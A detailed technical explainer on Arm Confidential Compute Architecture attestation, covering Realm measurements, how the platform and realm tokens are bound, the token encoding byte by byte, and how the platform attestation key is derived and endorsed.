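The Realm Initial Measurement is hard to predict because the Realm's owner may not know every choice the host's software makes. On Linux, that software is usually the KVM hypervisor and a virtual machine monitor (VMM), a program such as QEMU or kvmtool that assembles the virtual machine. In *Realm Initial Measurement calculation*, a developer who asked Arm for a calculator pointed out that the measurement depends on how these programs are implemented as well as on the contents of memory.

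Linaro, which develops open-source software for Arm systems, set out the options in *Virtual Machine Attestation on Arm CCA*, a 2025 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM. The easiest is to launch the Realm once and write down its RIM. The owner should do this on a machine it trusts, because the RIM from a first launch on the provider's server would reflect whatever the provider chose to load.

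An owner without such a machine can calculate the RIM offline with Linaro's `cca-realm-measurements`, a command-line program and library written in Rust. The user supplies the image files, the arguments that would start QEMU and a description of the host, and the tool prints the RIM. The calculation depends on the host's hardware capabilities, how the hypervisor builds page tables, the VMM's features, the position and order of the images, the initial register values and the firmware tables that describe the virtual hardware to the guest.

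Since there is no standard Arm virtual machine, Linaro also drafted one. Version 0.3 of its *Realm Virtual Machine specification* recommends the following order:

1. Declare all of the guest's RAM, using the largest page-table entries that fit.
2. Load the measured pages in ascending order of address.
3. Create the virtual processors, with only the first able to run.
4. Load any unmeasured pages.

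The specification then gives a memory layout for each VMM. kvmtool starts RAM at 0x80000000 and hashes with SHA-256 by default, while QEMU starts RAM at 0x40000000 and defaults to SHA-512. The same Linux kernel therefore has a different RIM under each VMM.

Offline calculation becomes impractical as the number of configurations grows. In the FOSDEM slides, the number of RIMs is the product of the numbers of VMM versions, processor counts, memory sizes, images and further options. With 4 VMM versions, 16 processor counts, 8 memory sizes and 10 images, an owner would need 5,120 Reference Values. The processor count affects the RIM because the firmware tables list every processor, even though only the first extends the RIM directly.

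### Linaro's event log for the RIM

In Linaro's third option, the Verifier calculates the expected RIM on each request, using a log of what the host did. *The Realm Measurements Log*, a design document that accompanies the tool, describes how the VMM logs an event for each step in constructing the Realm. One event might record the Realm's parameters, and another might record that the VMM loaded a firmware image with a certain hash at address 0. The VMM places the log in the Realm's memory, and the guest later sends it to the Verifier with the CCA token.

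The Verifier's database holds a list of page hashes for each approved image, instead of a RIM for each configuration. For each image in the log, the Verifier looks up the page hashes and repeats the RMM's calculation for each page. If the final value equals the RIM in the signed token, the log is accurate, so an untrusted host can safely write the log, as with the platform's Firmware Activity Log. Calculating thousands of hashes for every request would be slow, so Linaro suggests that the Verifier cache its results, because it expects a cloud workload to use only a few dozen configurations.

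The log and the firmware tables still pose risks. The host does not measure the log's contents, so any program that reads the log must handle malformed entries designed to exploit it. The host also writes the firmware tables, so a dishonest host could add a pointer to a fake initrd (the small file system Linux uses while starting), switch off security features through the kernel's parameters, or describe devices meant to trigger bugs in drivers. A matching RIM proves only that the log shows the tables the host loaded. The Verifier still has to generate the correct tables itself and compare them with the host's, or inspect the host's tables for anything suspicious. Linaro considered having the guest validate the tables instead, but judged that hardening every firmware and operating system would be too much work.

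Adoption has been uneven, and other projects have built their own offline calculators. Islet's *Remote Attestation Example* uses `kvmtool-rim-measurer`. Kunpeng's *Obtaining the cVM Reference Measurements*, from the documentation for Huawei's server processors, uses `gen_rim_ref`, which takes a firmware file and a hardware description. Each calculator has to match the host software it models.

The log shows less sign of adoption. In November 2024, Brucker submitted code for it to QEMU as a request for comments (*target/arm/kvm-rme*), explaining that without a log the Verifier has to guess where the host loaded everything and in what order. At FOSDEM in February 2025, Linaro still called its implementation a proof of concept and asked for standards for the log's format and the protocol that carries it. Around the same time, Linaro's *Building an RME stack for QEMU* listed Realm support in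 both QEMU and kvmtool as "in development", with the log on a separate branch. *The Realm Measurements Log* suggests label 44242 as a possible place for the log inside the CCA token. Frost and colleagues did not adopt this in their March 2026 draft, which has entries only for the platform and realm tokens.

According to TF-RMM's *Change-log and Release notes*, the open-source RMM has begun to follow version 2.0 of the specification. In the new code, the host loads a measured page with `RMI_RTT_DATA_MAP_INIT` instead of `RMI_DATA_CREATE`, the version 1.0 command described in Linaro's documents. Any change in what the RMM hashes will require a matching change in the calculators.

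### How the guest extends the REMs

The RIM covers only what the host loaded before the Realm started. For everything later, the RMM keeps four REMs for each Realm. They start at zero, and only software inside the Realm can change them, by calling `RSI_MEASUREMENT_EXTEND` with a value of up to 64 bytes, normally the hash of something it is about to run or use. The RMM combines that value with the register's current contents and stores the hash:

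new REM = H(old REM, value)

No command resets a REM to zero or sets it to a value the caller chooses, so a program can add to the record left by earlier software but cannot remove anything from it.

The role of the REMs depends on how the Realm boots. In a direct kernel boot, the VMM loads the Linux kernel and its initrd into memory before activation, so the RIM covers both. In a firmware boot, the VMM loads only a UEFI firmware image. The firmware then fetches the kernel and initrd from the host, hashes them and extends a REM with the hashes before starting the kernel. The RIM therefore identifies the firmware but not the kernel, and a Verifier has to check the REMs to find out which kernel is running.

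Boot software already takes such measurements for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with numbered registers called PCRs. *The Realm Measurements Log* proposes to reuse this software by assigning each PCR to a Realm register, following a mapping that Intel defined for its own confidential virtual machines.

| PCR | Realm register | Examples of what goes there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | RIM | The initial firmware |
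| 1 and 7 | REM0 | Hardware tables that the firmware receives from QEMU |
| 2–6 | REM1 | |
| 8–15 | REM2 | Files and kernel parameters measured by the GRUB boot loader; the initrd and parameters measured by Linux |
| 16 and above | REM3 | |

Under this mapping, several programs extend REM2 in turn, and the final hash depends on everything they measured and the order in which they measured it. Suppose an owner approves 5 kernels, 4 sets of kernel parameters and 6 initrds. With only the final hash, the Verifier needs a Reference Value for each of the 120 combinations, and more if the programs can take their measurements in different orders. With an event log, it needs only 15 hashes. It checks each logged hash against the approved list, replays the extensions from zero and compares the result with the signed REM. If a Realm fails the check, the log also shows which file was not on the approved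 list, which the final hash alone cannot show.

The firmware can extend a REM and add the matching log entry in a single operation, through an interface that UEFI already provides for TPMs. Linux makes the log available to applications as a file if the machine uses ACPI tables to describe its hardware. Linaro found no equivalent for machines that use a device tree, the other common format on Arm.

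### Two Realms with the same RIM

Suppose the model company runs two Realms from the same image, one for a hospital and one for a bank, each with its own fine-tuned model and decryption key. If the host constructs both in the same way, their RIMs are identical. The company can ask the provider to give each Realm a different RPV, and its key server can release the hospital's key only to a Realm whose token contains the hospital's RPV. Linaro's *Realm Virtual Machine specification* describes the RPV as a way to tell apart virtual machines that have the same RIM.

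The host chooses the RPV, however. The RMM includes it in the signed token, so nobody can alter it on the way to the Verifier, but a dishonest host can create both Realms with the hospital's RPV. The RMM rejects a new Realm if its internal identifier is already in use, but it does not check whether the RPV is. Both Realms would then qualify for the hospital's key. The host would not learn the key, because both would be running the company's approved software, but the bank's requests might reach a Realm with the hospital's data. To prevent that, the company has to authenticate its customers within the software, because the RPV does not prove that a Realm is unique.

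An RPV of all zeros usually means that nobody supplied one, since Linaro's specification makes zeros the default. The RPV also cannot replace a publisher's signature. According to Islet's *Realm metadata*, the first versions of Arm's security model and the RMM specification do not give a Realm a signed block of identity information. A Verifier therefore has no built-in way to accept "any release signed by the model company" and needs up-to-date Reference Values for each release.

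### Model weights loaded after launch

The Realm's software can decrypt the company's weights only after attestation, when the RIM is already fixed, so two Realms that serve different models have the same RIM if the same software loads the models.

This does little harm to the key request. If the company uses authenticated encryption, which detects any change to the encrypted file, its key will not decrypt a file that the host has substituted. But to prove to a customer which model is answering their questions, the software has to hash the weights, extend a REM with the result (REM3 would suit, because the boot programs described above don't use it) and then request a new token with the customer's nonce. The token from the key request can't prove this, because the RMM produced it before the software had decrypted the weights.

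Even the new token depends on the loading program to report what it loads. If the program extends REM3 with the hash of model X and then loads model Y without reporting it, the token will still indicate X. The RMM records the values that the guest supplies and does not check them against memory. The customer therefore has to verify the RIM and the boot measurements to identify the program, and someone has to review its code to confirm that it measures every model it loads. If the program measures both models when it replaces X with Y, REM3 becomes H(H(0, X), Y), where X and Y stand for the models' hashes. The register then reflects both models in the order they were loaded, and the program cannot return it to H(0, X).

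### A guest that never extends its REMs

Some guests never call `RSI_MEASUREMENT_EXTEND`, so the four REMs in their realm tokens are all zeros. These tokens are still valid because the CCA token specification (Frost et al.) requires the claim to be present but does not require the guest to have used the registers.

After a direct kernel boot, the owner may expect zeros. The RIM already covers the kernel and initrd, so if all the software is in the initrd, there is nothing left to measure. After a firmware boot, zeros mean that the firmware started a kernel without recording it. The host could have supplied any kernel, including one that sends the decryption key to the provider, and the RIM would still match because it covers only the firmware.

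A Verifier that checks the RIM but ignores the REMs would approve that Realm. An owner who uses firmware boot should therefore list the expected REM values, or the approved log entries, and reject zeros. The owner should also make sure that the approved firmware measures what it loads. Such firmware extends a REM before the kernel runs, so a malicious kernel cannot avoid detection by not extending the REMs itself.

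## How the two tokens are bound and encoded

The HES signs the platform token with the CPAK, and in the reference design the RMM signs the realm token with a different key, the RAK. The platform token's nonce links the two tokens because it is a hash of the public half of the RAK. Without this link, a Verifier that checked both signatures would learn only that some platform runs approved firmware and that the holder of some key has described a Realm. Before the model company releases its decryption key, it also needs to know that the RMM listed in the platform token signed the realm token.

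### The delegated model, step by step

Frost and colleagues call this arrangement the delegated model because the HES delegates the signing of Realm claims to the RMM. Arm's reference design uses the following sequence.

1. The HES derives the RAK, a public-private key pair, from a secret seed that the manufacturer programmed into the chip.
2. While starting up, the RMM requests the private half by calling the monitor with `RMM_ATTEST_GET_REALM_KEY`. The monitor fetches it from the HES and writes it to a buffer that it shares with the RMM.
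3. The RMM works out the public half, hashes it and submits the hash through the monitor with `RMM_ATTEST_GET_PLAT_TOKEN`.
4. The HES puts the hash in the platform token's nonce claim and signs the token with the CPAK.
5. Later, software in a Realm requests a CCA token and supplies the Verifier's challenge.
6. The RMM puts the challenge, the Realm's measurements and the public half of the RAK into a realm token, and signs it with the private half.
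7. The RMM wraps the two tokens together and returns them to the Realm.

Trusted Firmware-A's *RMM-EL3 Communication interface* defines the two calls to the monitor and supports only one elliptic curve for the RAK, P-384. The monitor can return a long platform token in pieces, or signal the RMM to retry if the HES is busy. The monitor and the HES exchange these messages through a hardware mailbox, according to *AP*, Arm's page on attestation in its server reference designs.

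The RMM must request the key before it requests the platform token. According to a comment in *Merge changes from topic "delegated_attest" into integration*, a set of changes to the monitor's source code, this order prevents any other key from being tied to the platform token. Trusted Firmware's published code for the root of trust accordingly records whether the RMM has requested the key, and includes a function that verifies the submitted hash.

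### How the HES derives the RAK

Trusted Firmware-M's *Delegated Attestation Service Integration Guide* describes a derivation in two phases. The guide uses the PSA name, Initial Attestation Key, for the key that signs the platform token, because the same service can run on other kinds of device. If D is a function that turns a secret and some further inputs into a new secret, the derivation looks like this in outline:

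boot secret = D(seed, lifecycle state, hash of the RSE's next boot loader, ...)

RAK = D(boot secret, firmware measurements)

The same inputs always produce the same key, so a server that restarts with unchanged firmware gets the same RAK. A change to any firmware image or to the lifecycle state produces a different one. If the provider installs a doctored RMM, the HES gives it a different RAK from the one a genuine RMM would have received on that server.

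### How a guest requests the token

Software in a Realm gets its attestation token through two calls. It first passes the 64-byte challenge to the RMM with `RSI_ATTESTATION_TOKEN_INIT`, which returns the token's maximum length. It then calls `RSI_ATTESTATION_TOKEN_CONTINUE` to collect the token in pieces. In the header file from Trusted Firmware (2022), the second call takes the address of a buffer, an offset within it and its size, and returns the size of the piece that the RMM wrote. In the RMM's source code, also from Trusted Firmware, a guest that makes the second call without a successful first one gets an error.

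The interface has changed as tokens have grown. According to Arm's release notes, the RMM specification limited a token to 4 KB until July 2023. That October, Arm made the first call return an upper bound on the token's size, so a guest can allocate enough memory before it starts collecting the token.

Applications on Linux do not make these calls themselves. Mujawar (2024), in *virt*, proposed a driver named `arm-cca-guest`, which connects the calls to configfs-tsm, a file-based kernel interface for attestation reports. An application proceeds as follows:

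1. It creates a directory under `/sys/kernel/config/tsm/report/`.
2. It writes the 64-byte challenge to a file named `inblob` in that directory.
3. It reads the CCA token from a file named `outblob`.

The Linux kernel driver repeats the second RMM call while the result is `RSI_INCOMPLETE`, and checks that the pieces together do not exceed the length given in advance. Other confidential-computing technologies use the same files, so the output format depends on the machine. An application can read a third file, `provider`, to identify the format.

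The Linux kernel documentation recommends including a nonce to prevent replay but does not restrict the input. Mujawar's sample commands fill `inblob` with random bytes that the guest generates, which is enough to test the driver. A remote Verifier cannot tell when the guest chose those bytes, so a real application has to write the Verifier's challenge to `inblob` instead.

A Realm can also request a token before Linux starts. Arm has written a library function that lets UEFI guest firmware do this with the same two calls. The firmware could use the token to obtain a disk key, for example.

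### The direct model

Frost and colleagues also allow a direct model, which has no RAK. The RMM assembles the Realm's claims, including the Verifier's challenge, and hashes them all. It sends that hash to the HES as the nonce for a new platform token. The HES signs the platform token with the CPAK, and the RMM returns it with the unsigned Realm claims. Changing any Realm claim would change the hash, so the signature on the platform token protects both sets of claims.

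| | Delegated model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| Platform nonce | Hash of the RAK's public half | Hash of the Realm's claims |
| Signatures in the evidence | Two | One |
| Work for the HES | One signature can serve many requests | One signature per request |
| Signing key outside the HES | The RAK, held by the RMM | None |
| Age of the platform claims | Unknown to the Verifier | More recent than the challenge |

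If a server runs 200 Realms and each requests ten tokens a day, the HES has to produce 2,000 signatures a day under the direct model. The HES may be a small microcontroller that also handles other security tasks, and any tenant could slow it down by requesting tokens repeatedly. Under the delegated model, the HES might need to sign only once after startup, and the RMM produces the 2,000 signatures on the much faster main processor.

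In the delegated model, the private RAK leaves the HES, so an attacker who copies it can keep producing false descriptions of Realms on any computer, even after losing control of the server. The direct model prevents this because the HES must sign each description. Under either model, a modified or compromised RMM could still describe a Realm falsely, because even in the direct model the HES signs a hash without seeing the claims behind it.

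Trusted Firmware-A describes an optional call, `RMM_EL3_TOKEN_SIGN`, that lets an RMM without the private half of the RAK have realm tokens signed by the monitor, the HES or another mechanism on the platform. The RMM places each request in one queue and collects the signature from another. This keeps the delegated token format and removes the key from the RMM, but if the HES does the signing, it again has to produce a signature for every request.

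The direct model is much less developed than the delegated one. Frost and colleagues require it to have its own platform profile and its own label for the Realm claims, but they define neither, and their worked example is still marked "TODO". A vendor that chose the direct model would have to supply a profile document, and Verifiers would need new code to support that model.

### What the binding depends on

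In the delegated model, the case for treating the two tokens as a single piece of evidence has six premises:

1. Only the HES on a genuine platform can sign with that platform's CPAK, a fact that the manufacturer has to vouch for.
2. The HES puts a hash in the nonce only if it belongs to the RAK that it derived for the firmware it measured.
3. The public key in the realm token has that hash, and nobody can find a different key that does.
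4. Outside the HES, only the RMM can use the private half of the RAK.
5. The RMM describes Realms truthfully, which the Verifier judges from the RMM's measurement in the platform token.
6. The challenge is new, so nobody could have signed it in advance.

If all six conditions hold, the approved RMM signed the realm token after the Verifier issued its challenge, and the claims about the Realm are true. The Verifier can check the matching hash and the challenge, but it has to rely on the platform's design to make the HES behave correctly and keep the RAK secret. Even if all six conditions hold, the software presenting the evidence may have relayed it from another Realm.

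The order of the checks matters because the realm token contains the key for checking its own signature. Anyone can generate a key pair, put the public key in a set of false claims and sign them with the private key. The Verifier can rely on the signature only after it has matched the public key to the nonce of a platform token that it trusts.

#### A platform token from another server

Suppose the provider owns two servers. One runs approved firmware, and the other runs a doctored RMM that reports the RIM the model company expects, whatever program is running. The doctored server's own platform token would reveal the wrong firmware, so the provider attaches the approved server's platform token instead, which it can copy from any CCA token that server produces.

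Both signatures are valid, but the nonce in the platform token is a hash of the approved server's RAK, while the realm token contains the other server's RAK. The Verifier finds the mismatch and rejects the evidence. The provider could copy the approved server's public key into the realm token, but it could not produce a valid signature without the matching private key. If the Verifier skips the comparison, it accepts the mismatched pair and the company sends its key to the doctored server. Frost and colleagues therefore make the check mandatory. The wrapper does not prevent this attack, because neither signature covers it and anyone can put two tokens into a new one.

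#### A leaked RAK

Suppose instead that an attacker exploits a flaw in the approved RMM and copies the private half of its RAK. The attacker can write a realm token with the expected RIM and the Verifier's latest challenge, sign it on a laptop and attach the server's genuine platform token. Every check passes, even though the Realm the token describes may not exist.

Restarting the server doesn't help, because the HES derives the same RAK again. A firmware update gives the server a new RAK, but the attacker can keep using the old one with the old platform token, because that token's signature is still valid and it has no expiry date. Patching the flaw therefore doesn't shut the attacker out unless the Verifier also rejects at least one of the old firmware measurements or treats the server's CPAK as revoked.

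#### An old platform token

A provider could also save a platform token while a server runs approved firmware, then restart the server with a doctored RMM and try to reuse the token. The reference design prevents this because the changed firmware measurements give the doctored RMM a different RAK, which does not match the nonce in the saved token.

This protection comes from how Trusted Firmware-M derives the key. The token draft requires the HES to derive the RAK but does not list the inputs. If a vendor derived it from the seed alone, the doctored RMM would receive the same key as the genuine one and could pair false Realm claims with the saved platform token. The Verifier would receive two valid signatures, a matching hash and a new challenge. The token does not show how the platform derives its RAK, so the Verifier has to get that information from the vendor or from a certification report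 for the Implementation ID.

### How old the platform claims can be

Under the delegated model, the Verifier's challenge appears only in the realm token. A matching challenge therefore shows that the holder of the RAK signed the Realm's claims recently, but the platform token may be weeks old. It has no timestamp, and its nonce stays the same until the RAK changes.

The documents don't specify how often the RMM should obtain a new platform token. Frost and colleagues explain the binding by describing an RMM that obtains a key at startup and requests the platform token with the key's hash. But when they describe normal operation, the RMM obtains a platform token in response to a Realm's request. The monitor interface allows either approach, since submitting the hash again can cause the HES to generate a new token. The Verifier cannot tell which approach a server uses.

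The key derivation limits the damage. If a server restarts with different firmware or in a different lifecycle state, its RAK changes, and the old platform token no longer matches. Changes that take place without a restart are harder to detect:

- After a live firmware update, an RMM that kept its earlier key and platform token would still present evidence of the old build.
- If an engineer can enable debugging without a restart, a saved token will continue to report the state as "secured".
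- The optional claim for components added at runtime, such as a memory device, will omit anything that the operator attached after the HES signed the token.

A vendor can avoid all three by having the RMM fetch a new key and platform token after each such change, and a company with a strict policy should ask whether its vendor does this. The direct model does not have this issue because the HES cannot sign the hash of a challenge before the Verifier issues it.

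Frost and colleagues also permit epoch handles in place of nonces. An epoch handle is a value that a trusted service distributes at intervals, so evidence containing the current handle was produced in the current interval. A Verifier then does not have to challenge each machine separately, but it accepts any evidence from the same interval. The handle takes the place of the challenge in the realm token, so, like the challenge, it does not date the platform claims.

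### The worked example, byte by byte

The draft's delegated example is 2,147 bytes long: 1,522 for the platform token, 601 for the realm token and 24 for the wrapper. The wrapper follows the IETF's Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW), a format for bundling attestation messages and labelling each with its type. In the table, a tag is a number that identifies the kind of data after it.

| Bytes | Meaning |
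|---|---|
| `d9 03 8b` | Tag 907, a CCA token |
| `a2` | A map with two entries |
| `19 ac ca` | Label 44234, the platform token |
| `82` | A list of two items |
| `19 01 07` | 263, the type of the message |
| `59 05 f2` | A string of 1,522 bytes, the signed platform token |
| `19 ac d1` | Label 44241, the realm token |
| `82` | A list of two items |
| `19 01 07` | 263 again |
| `59 02 59` | A string of 601 bytes, the signed realm token |

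The labels are easier to recognise in hexadecimal, where 44234 is ACCA and 44241 is ACD1. In the registry of content formats for CoAP, a web protocol for small devices, 263 stands for the media type `application/eat+cwt`. This identifies an EAT encoded as a CBOR Web Token but not its profile, so a Verifier still has to read the profile claim inside to distinguish CCA from other EAT profiles.

Each of the two long strings contains a COSE_Sign1 structure. The platform token's begins and ends as follows.

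| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `d2` | Tag 18, COSE_Sign1 |
| `84` | A list of four items |
| `44 a1 01 38 22` | The protected header, in which parameter 1, the algorithm, is -35 |
| `a0` | An empty unprotected header |
| `59 05 85` | The payload, a string of 1,413 bytes |
| `aa` | A map with ten claims |
| ... | The claims |
| `58 60` | The signature, a string of 96 bytes |

CBOR stores a negative number as -1 minus a non-negative one. The byte 38 introduces such a number, and hexadecimal 22 is 34, so the value is -1 - 34 = -35. In COSE, -35 stands for ES384, an elliptic-curve signature over a SHA-384 hash. With a P-384 key, the signature is two 48-byte numbers, which make up the 96 bytes.

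Further into the payload, the bytes `19 09 5b 19 30 03` encode the lifecycle claim, whose value is 12291 (0x3003, or "secured"). The ten claims are the nine mandatory ones and the verification service hint.

The realm token has the same structure, with a 492-byte payload of nine claims and another 96-byte signature. Its personalization value is readable text, a variation on "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." Neither token's header identifies the key that signed it, so the Verifier uses the Implementation ID and Instance ID in the platform claims to find the CPAK, and takes the RAK from the realm claims.

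The platform signature in this example was made for an older version of the claims, but Frost and colleagues print both example private keys, so a developer who needs a valid test token can sign a corrected copy. No real Verifier should ever accept these keys, because their private halves are published.

### Why the Verifier must hash the exact bytes

Under label 44237, the realm token stores the RAK's public half as a string of 107 bytes. The string contains a COSE_Key, the standard CBOR structure for a key:

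`a4 01 02 20 02 21 58 30 [48 bytes] 22 58 30 [48 bytes]`

The realm public key is encoded as a 107-byte map with four entries: the key type (elliptic curve), the curve (P-384), and the x and y coordinates of the key's point on the curve. To check the binding, the Verifier hashes these 107 bytes and compares the result with the nonce in the platform token.

A programmer might instead let a library decode the key, then encode it again and hash the result. The key would be mathematically identical, but its bytes could differ because CBOR allows several encodings of the same value. An encoder can write the number 2 as `02` or as `18 02`, and it can list the entries of a map in any order. A library could also drop optional entries from the COSE_Key, such as a key identifier. Any of these differences would change the hash, and the Verifier would reject a genuine token.

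The CCA profile makes such differences more likely. Frost and colleagues state that the profile does not aim for CBOR's preferred encoding, which uses the shortest form of each number and length, and they require Verifiers to accept variations. The worked example uses the shortest forms, so a parser that handles it correctly may still fail on a valid token from another implementation.

The choice of hash function can also cause errors. The example uses SHA-384 in its signatures but SHA-256 to hash the RAK, as claim 44240 indicates. A Verifier that chose the binding hash based on the signature algorithm would compute a 48-byte hash and compare it with a 32-byte nonce.

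### From the 1.0 profiles to the 2.0 profiles

In July 2024, the first version of the draft from Frost and colleagues defined a token with the same two-layer design but a different encoding. The table compares that version with the March 2026 version.

| | July 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outer tag | 399 | 907 |
| Entries 44234 and 44241 | A byte string | A list with the number 263 and a byte string |
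| Platform profile | `tag:arm.com,2023:cca_platform#1.0.0` | `tag:arm.com,2024:cca_platform#2.0.0` |
| Realm profile | `tag:arm.com,2023:realm#1.0.0` | `tag:arm.com,2024:realm#2.0.0` |
| Client ID (2394) | Not defined | Mandatory |
| Memory encryption policy (44243) | Not defined | Mandatory |
| Firmware measurement | Described as a hash of the component | H(0 \|\| H(component)), extended by live updates |

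A parser written for the older format fails on the first bytes of a new token, which are `d9 03 8b` instead of `d9 01 8f`. If it ignores the tag, it can match the familiar labels 44234 and 44241, but it then fails because the next item is a list instead of a byte string. If it also handles the list, it reaches profile names that it does not recognise. Fixing only the wrapper and removing the profile check produces a parser that reads the claims but may misinterpret them. For instance, Reference Values calculated under the older text will not match the new firmware measurements.

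A parser written only for the newer format rejects older tokens because of their wrapper. Even with the wrapper removed, it would reject them because they lack a client ID and memory encryption policy. A parser written for the older format, by contrast, can ignore the claims that the newer format added.

Arm had changed the encoding before. In December 2022, it changed the RMM specification to wrap each token in a byte string, and in July 2024 it turned the profile claim into a versioned tag. Very old samples may therefore fail even in a parser that supports both versions in the table.

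Verifiers will probably need to support both for some time. In a note on backwards compatibility, the March 2026 draft calls version 1.0 "theoretical", but Trusted Firmware-A still publishes a sample token with that profile. Islet documents an RMM that follows version 1.0 of the RMM specification, while TF-RMM has moved its guest interface to a beta of version 2.0. A Verifier can tell the two wrappers apart by their tags, then read the profile in each token to choose the rules for its claims.

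However, it should not use the media type that accompanies the token to choose a parser. The March 2026 draft still gives the old profile name for the media type, so a sender that follows the draft will mislabel a token in the new format.

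## Who vouches for the platform's signing key

Anyone with a laptop can forge an internally consistent CCA token. The forger generates two key pairs and calls one the CPAK and the other the RAK. They then copy the firmware hashes from a genuine server's token, invent a Realm with the RIM that the model company expects, and sign the platform and Realm tokens. The platform nonce matches the hash of the RAK, the challenge is new and both signatures are valid. But no HES holds the forger's CPAK, and the Verifier can learn this only from someone who knows which keys belong to real chips.

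*SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing* formally analyzes the protocol using ProVerif, a tool for checking cryptographic protocols, and also assumes that the Verifier already has the public half of the CPAK.

### What the specifications leave to the implementer

Frost and colleagues let the implementer decide how to derive the CPAK, the key the HES uses to sign platform tokens. *Arm CCA Security Model 1.0* (Arm, 2021) allows the supply chain to program either the key itself into the chip or another secret from which the chip derives it. Some of this work has to happen where the silicon is made, but the last steps may happen later, even online when the owner first uses the machine. A vendor may also use one-time CPAKs.

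The security model is stricter about the secrets themselves. They must be in tamper-resistant storage on the chip, only the HES may access them directly, and they cannot change once the chip is in service. Two of them matter for the CPAK:

- The *hardware unique key* (HUK) is a random value that differs on every chip. Nobody may collect a copy, including the manufacturer.
- The *group unique key* (GUK) is a random value shared by a group of chips with the same security properties. The manufacturer may hold it briefly while programming the chips but may not keep it.

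### How the Runtime Security Engine derives the key

The RSE, which acts as the HES in Arm's reference designs, derives the CPAK afresh at startup. Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE key management* describes hardware that lets the RSE's software use the HUK and GUK without ever reading them:

1. The manufacturer writes both keys into one-time programmable memory in the lifecycle manager. On production chips, software cannot read them back.
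2. At startup, the lifecycle manager counts the zero bits in each key and compares the result with a stored count. This kind of memory can change a 0 to a 1 but never a 1 to a 0, so any alteration lowers the count.
3. The lifecycle manager sends the keys over a private connection to a key management unit, which passes them over another private connection to a cryptographic accelerator.
4. Startup code that nobody can update tells the accelerator to derive the secrets for attestation, one for the CPAK and another for the RAK.
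5. The same code disables the HUK and GUK until the next hard reset, before the second boot loader runs.

In outline, with D standing for the same kind of function as in the RAK's derivation:

CPAK seed = D(HUK or GUK, fixed label, ...)

The attestation service then generates the key pair from this seed. An attacker who takes over the RSE's later firmware may be able to misuse the derived keys, but cannot access the HUK or GUK they are derived from. The documentation describes D as "RSA-based", probably a mistake for "AES-based", since the documentation also limits this hardware path to AES.

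### One key per chip or one per group

Arm's documents and code differ on which secret the CPAK is derived from. Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE integration guide* names the GUK, and *Runtime Security Engine*, a page on Arm's server reference designs, shows the seeds for both the CPAK and the RAK being derived from the GUK. But version 2.2.0 of the Trusted Firmware-M code uses the HUK, and a comment in it calls the GUK "a typo in the spec".

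In May 2025, Tabata, an architect on the Fujitsu team developing the MONAKA processor with CCA support, asked on the project's mailing list which of the two was right. Raef Coles, an Arm engineer, replied that both are possible and that the choice is a trade-off between privacy and limiting the damage from a compromise.

Arm's security model recommends that a group of chips share a CPAK to protect privacy. If every chip has its own CPAK, anyone who collects tokens can use the Instance ID to tell which Realms share a server. With a group key, the Instance ID identifies only the group.

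The drawback of a group key is that an attacker who extracts it from one chip can forge platform tokens for the whole group. Suppose a provider has 10,000 servers in ten groups of 1,000. One compromised chip makes platform tokens from 1,000 servers untrustworthy, and the attacker doesn't need access to any of those servers, since a chip from the same group bought elsewhere contains the same key. If each chip has its own key instead, the endorser can revoke the compromised one without affecting the other 9,999 servers. A key per chip is the better choice for the model company because its weights are worth stealing. The provider learns nothing new from a per-chip key, and the company may not mind if others can tell which of its Realms share a server.

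The choice also affects the RAK. Arm advises vendors to derive it similarly to the CPAK, because a RAK unique to one server would identify that server even if the CPAK did not. But if the RAK seed comes from the GUK and nothing else in the derivation differs between chips, all servers in a group that run the same firmware in the same lifecycle state have the same RAK. An attacker who copied this key from one server could then pair false Realm claims with a genuine platform token from any of the others.

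#### Getting the public half out of the chip

If each chip has its own CPAK, the manufacturer has to collect 10,000 public keys without letting a false one into the list. In the scheme Coles described to Tabata, the chip outputs its public key and a tag that authenticates the key while the manufacturer is programming the chip. The chip computes the tag with a secret derived from the RTL key, a 256-bit value built into the RSE hardware. The manufacturer checks the tag and adds the public key to a database of valid devices.

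Checking the tag requires the secret that produced it, so an outside Verifier cannot check it and has to accept the manufacturer's statement that the check succeeded. In July 2025 the public Trusted Firmware-M code did not yet include this export step, although Coles believed that Arm had an internal version.

Tabata suggested signing the public keys with a key derived from the GUK instead. Coles thought this would be acceptable, and pointed out that a manufacturer can replace a compromised GUK without redesigning the chip, which it cannot do with the RTL key. But the hardware protects the GUK less strictly. The RSE can use it at every startup without limit, so an attacker trying to recover the key can take as many power measurements as they like.

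### Key lookup and certificate chains

In Arm's reference design, the CPAK is a raw public key, with no certificate attached. An authorised endorser gives it to the Verifier together with the platform's Implementation ID and Instance ID. Frost and colleagues also let a vendor use a certified key. An X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, is a signed statement about who holds a public key. The signer usually has a certificate too, and the chain ends at a root certificate authority (CA) that the Verifier trusts.

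Suppose the model company's Verifier receives a token from a server it has not seen before. With a key lookup, it proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the Implementation ID and Instance ID from the platform claims, which it cannot trust yet.
2. It finds the record for those two IDs in its database and checks that the endorser has not revoked the key.
3. It checks the token's signature with the key in the record.

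The Verifier can safely use the IDs before checking the signature. If an attacker has changed them, the Verifier finds either no record or a different key, and the signature check fails.

With a certificate chain, the steps are different:

1. The Verifier reads `x5t`, a hash of the CPAK's certificate, from the protected header of the COSE_Sign1 structure.
2. It takes the certificates from `x5chain` in the unprotected header and confirms that the CPAK's certificate has that hash.
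3. It checks each certificate's signature with the key in the next one, until it reaches a root that it already holds. It also checks the certificates' expiry dates and whether the CA has revoked any of them.
4. It checks the token's signature with the key in the CPAK's certificate.

The token's signature does not cover `x5chain`, but an attacker gains nothing by changing it, because an altered certificate no longer matches its hash or its issuer's signature. A verifier can't trust a root certificate just because it arrives inside the token, since anyone can make one. Vendors may also put the CA certificates in an additional entry of the CCA token's wrapper.

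For 10,000 servers with a key each, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Key lookup | Certificate chain |
|---|---|---|
| What the Verifier stores | 10,000 key records | One root certificate |
| A newly installed server | Fails until its record reaches the Verifier | Passes once the CA has certified its key |
| Use without a network | Possible with a local copy of the database | Possible if the token includes the chain |
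| Revocation | The Verifier marks or deletes the record | The CA publishes a list or answers queries |
| Cost per token | None | The size of the certificates |
| What identifies the key | The Instance ID | The Instance ID, `x5t` and the certificate |

Certificates save a Verifier more storage when each chip has its own key than when a group of chips shares one. Ten groups need only ten key records, which the Verifier can easily keep up to date.

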